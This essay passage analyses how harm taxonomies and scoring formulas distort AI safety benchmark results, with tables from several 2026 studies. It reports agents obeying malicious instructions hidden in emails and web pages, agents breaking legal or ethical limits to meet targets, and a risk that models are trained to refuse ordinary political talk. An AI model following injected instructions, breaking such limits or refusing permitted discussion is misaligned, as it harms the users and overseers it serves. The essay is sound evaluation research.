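A person or an LLM judge then compares each reply with the hazard's definition. For most of the 2024 hazards, a reply was unsafe if it enabled, encouraged or endorsed the harm, and acceptable if it only gave facts about it. The definition of self-harm includes eating disorders but excludes fad diets and negative body image. If a user who hates her body asks how to lose weight quickly and the chatbot recommends a fad diet, a judge who follows the definition should pass the reply, even if a clinician would object. A "safe" result can therefore mean either that the judge looked for a harm and found none, or that the definition didn't cover the harm.

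A missing category is even harder to notice when results are averaged across hazards. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 2% of the prompts for each of the seven tested hazards, and would do so for 30% of privacy prompts. Its average unsafe rate would be 2% without the privacy category and 5.5% with it.

Merged categories have a similar effect. The non-violent crimes category had six subcategories, ranging from human trafficking to fake goods. If all six have the same number of prompts, and a chatbot helps with 30% of requests about financial crime and 1% in each of the other five, the unsafe rate for the category is 5.8%. A reader would see a mild general weakness and miss the serious problem with financial crime. Publishing results for each subcategory would reveal it.

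An average across categories also gives each one the same weight, however often users ask about it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model:

| Category | Requests not refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
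|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column applies their formula to the other two. Their own table gives different results for violence and sexual content, apparently because they swapped the two categories' shares. Weights other than frequency can also be sensible, since one bad reply about suicide may matter more than a thousand explicit stories. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes the average depend on how finely the taxonomy divides each subject.

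These problems all concern construct validity, which is whether a score is a defensible stand-in for what it is supposed to measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies for proxies, because builders first replace the idea of safety with a set of prompts, then replace the replies with a number. In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, 68% used isolated single exchanges, and 81% tested only risks that the builders had defined in advance. Only 34% specified which risks they covered and which they left out. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating these counts as indicative.

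### How the list spread

MLCommons released the full benchmark in December 2024 under the name AILuminate, with 12 hazards. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 MLCommons hazards to test Arabic language models. Its list matches the earlier 2024 list except that it has no category for elections. It defines specialised advice as advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law or finance, so a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date has no obvious place in the results. Readers of the earlier list could see that elections had no tests.

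Several safety classifiers, which developers use to filter or grade a model's output, also follow the MLCommons taxonomy. Abdelnasser and colleagues name Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, both of which they considered as judges for their benchmark, *SalamahBench*. Both classifiers cover the 13 hazards from 2024, including elections, and add a category for misuse of tools that run code. But the benchmark's prompts and human labels cover only 12 of the 13 hazards. Comparing a judge with those labels can show how well it handles the 12, but not whether it would recognise a harmful answer about elections.

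Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, have no category in any of these lists. If a developer trains a model against one of these classifiers, the model's behaviour could have the same gap. A benchmark based on the same taxonomy would then show improvement from the training but still not detect the omitted harm.

### When splitting a category raises the score

The number of categories can affect a score even when every error is on record. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, which introduced the DEFT taxonomy, converts the errors in each category into a score. With $D$ records and $E$ errors in a category,

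$$S = D\cos\left(\frac{E}{D}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right).$$

An agent with 40 errors in 100 records scores 80.9. If the team splits the category in two and 20 errors fall into each half, both halves score 95.1, and so does their average, although the agent is no better. The score rises mainly because each half is still compared with all 100 records. Without the cosine, a score of 100 minus the number of errors would still rise from 60 to 80.

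The published rankings are less vulnerable than this example suggests. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* doesn't score its 14 categories separately. It scores three groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation), generally takes a plain average of the three, and uses the same groups for every agent. With simple subtraction, the ranking would depend only on each agent's total errors. With the cosine, it also depends on how the errors are spread. Working backwards from the published scores gives these approximate error counts for two of the agents:

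| | WebThinker | Tongyi-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 48 | 80 |
| Retrieval errors | 84 | 80 |
| Generation errors | 94 | 69 |
| Total | 226 | 229 |
| Published average score | 35.73 | 36.20 |

Tongyi made slightly more errors but scored higher, because the formula gives higher scores when errors are spread evenly. Among the agents whose averages match their three scores, only this pair changes places, so the effect on the ranking is small.

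Two averages in the table don't match the scores they are based on. The three scores for AFM, another agent, average 39.1, but the table lists 36.86, which drops AFM from just above MiroFlow and OpenManus to below both. The table lists 72.89 for Gemini, whose three scores average 92.3, but Gemini comes first either way.

Moving a category between groups could matter more. An agent with 20 reasoning errors, 20 retrieval errors and 80 generation errors averages 73.7. If the team moved a category with 30 of those errors from generation to retrieval, the average would rise to 78.8.

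The formula also penalizes rare errors very little. In a group of 100 records, the first five errors lower the score by 0.3 points, while going from 80 errors to 85 lowers it by 7.6. The paper uses this curve so that tiny differences between reliable systems don't count for much. That is reasonable for scoring the quality of research reports, but on a safety benchmark with the same formula, five leaks of private data in 100 records would barely lower the score.

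### An expert survey built on 24 risks

Taxonomies also determine what experts can rate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Over three Delphi rounds in late 2025, experts gave ratings and reasons, saw other people's responses and could revise their own. The published probabilities are averages across the panel, so a few very worried experts can raise a figure even when most of the panel gave lower estimates.

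For each risk, experts estimated the chance of different levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level was catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations carried on as they were, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five risks.

These counts depend partly on how the taxonomy divides the risks. Suppose two kinds of attack each have an independent 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. Neither would count as a risk above 10% if listed separately, but a category combining them would, at 15.4%. The survey's category for weapons and cyberattacks combines malicious software, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. It also overlaps with the category for dangerous capabilities, and Saeri and colleagues say an AI system that helps someone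 make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both. Adding up the 24 probabilities would therefore count some disasters twice.

The experts also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the main figure leaves the result out. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, but not harm to AI systems. The instructions were to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a judgment of the risk.

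Leaving AI welfare out of the figure was probably better than ranking a number that experts couldn't interpret, and the paper explains the omission. Its summary still says that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, which appears to include AI welfare. Someone who sees only the figure could easily conclude that the experts weren't asked about AI welfare.

### Why agent benchmarks disagree

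Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other data. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks legal or ethical constraints to meet a target. These are the unsafe rates for four of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
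|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree completely, was 0.10 across the four benchmarks (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.25 on average, so the rankings show no sign of agreement.

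The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. The calculation used the 11 models with complete results. On InjecAgent, ten of them failed no cases and the other failed one case in 50. InjecAgent barely separates the models, so most of the evidence comes from the other three benchmarks.

Benchmarks that measure different risks are likely to disagree somewhat. A model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still follow a malicious instruction in an email. Merging these two risks into a single "agent safety" category would hide the difference between them.

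Two benchmarks can share a category and still give opposite results for the same model. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test hidden instructions, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every AgentDojo case in the sample and none of the InjecAgent cases. Different categories can't explain that gap. Both benchmarks also use fixed rules to check for particular actions and give agents a limited set of tools, but their attacks and tasks differ, and AgentDojo's environment is more realistic. The study didn't vary these features one at a time, so it can't show which one caused the gap.

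### Categories from one country, tests in another

A list of harms also contains value judgments. MLCommons limited its hate category to groups that discrimination law commonly protects, so it left out people targeted for their politics or profession. It states this limit openly, and a reader who disagrees can add those groups. Many builders explain less. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues found that only 38% of the 210 benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels. The researchers recommend that builders state whose values they used, whether those of experts, policymakers or the people affected.

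The choice is easier to see when a list made in one region is used in another. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, scored 27 safety benchmarks on whether their harm categories came from the places they tested. A benchmark got 0 for applying a Western taxonomy everywhere, 1 for adapting one, and 2 for deriving its categories locally. The average was 0.81, with twelve benchmarks scoring 0 and seven scoring 2. A second person rescored a sample of the wider collection, and agreement was fairly good on this question (kappa of 0.71) but only moderate across all the questions.

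PolyGuard, which applies the MLCommons taxonomy in 17 languages, was among those that scored 0. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia, has seven categories that neither MLCommons nor Llama Guard includes. They cover subjects such as regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretations of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Translating the MLCommons prompts into Indonesian wouldn't produce tests for these.

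Local categories aren't automatically better. If a local benchmark treats talk of separatism as a harm, developers may train models to refuse ordinary political discussion. It still matters who chose the categories and whose interests they serve.

Builders can also lose a category when they translate a test. SafetyBench, which has Chinese and English versions, dropped "Sensitive Topics" because the correct answers to political questions differed systematically between the two languages. This made the versions easier to compare, but it removed the questions on which the two audiences disagreed most.

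It is harder to show that local categories find more unsafe behaviour. FLAMES, a benchmark based partly on Chinese values, got unsafe replies from ChatGPT in 53% of cases, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese benchmarks. But FLAMES also used more adversarial prompts, which may explain much of the difference. A fairer test would use equally difficult prompts for the local and standard categories.

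A classifier's score can also vary greatly by language when the categories stay the same. On RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, the classifier WildGuard scored an F1 of 78.89% on Singlish, a local creole, and 2.32% on Tamil. WildGuard seems barely able to recognise harmful text in Tamil, which a better taxonomy wouldn't fix.

### The case for a shared list

If every team writes its own category list, readers can't tell whether different results for two models reflect the models or the teams' definitions of harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that developers had applied consistently across leading models. A shared list would remove one source of confusion. *SalamahBench* presents each of 8,270 harmful requests in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, under the same 12 categories,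 so its researchers can check whether a dialect weakens a model's safeguards against one hazard while the model's overall score barely changes.

A shared list of categories can also show which risks evaluations miss. Li, Fung and colleagues sorted the 40 agent benchmarks into ten risk categories and found that none mainly tested robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request. That gap would have been much harder to see if each benchmark had used its own categories. The researchers recommend shared risk categories and a common set of eight to ten benchmarks that cover all of them.

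The main risk of a shared category list is that evaluations built on it repeat its omissions. If one team leaves elections off its list, another team's benchmark may cover them, but this is much less likely when most benchmarks and classifiers follow the same list. Shared categories alone wouldn't make scores comparable, as AgentDojo and InjecAgent show. Teams would also need to share at least some prompts and judging rules.

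A reasonable arrangement would be for every team to report results for a shared set of categories and to report its local categories separately. Each version of the list would need a date and a record of categories added, merged or removed. Prompts could carry several labels, which MLCommons was already considering in 2024, so that benchmark builders wouldn't have to leave out prompts that fit more than one category, such as a terrorist's request for nerve gas. Teams would also need to keep searching for harms outside the list, because they have less reason to look when everyone trusts the standard.

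Evaluators should also keep the models' replies so they can relabel them when a new category is added, instead of starting again. MLCommons didn't publish the replies from its 2024 tests because some could have helped people cause harm. In such cases, only evaluators with access could relabel the replies, and even they would find only the harms that the original prompts elicited.
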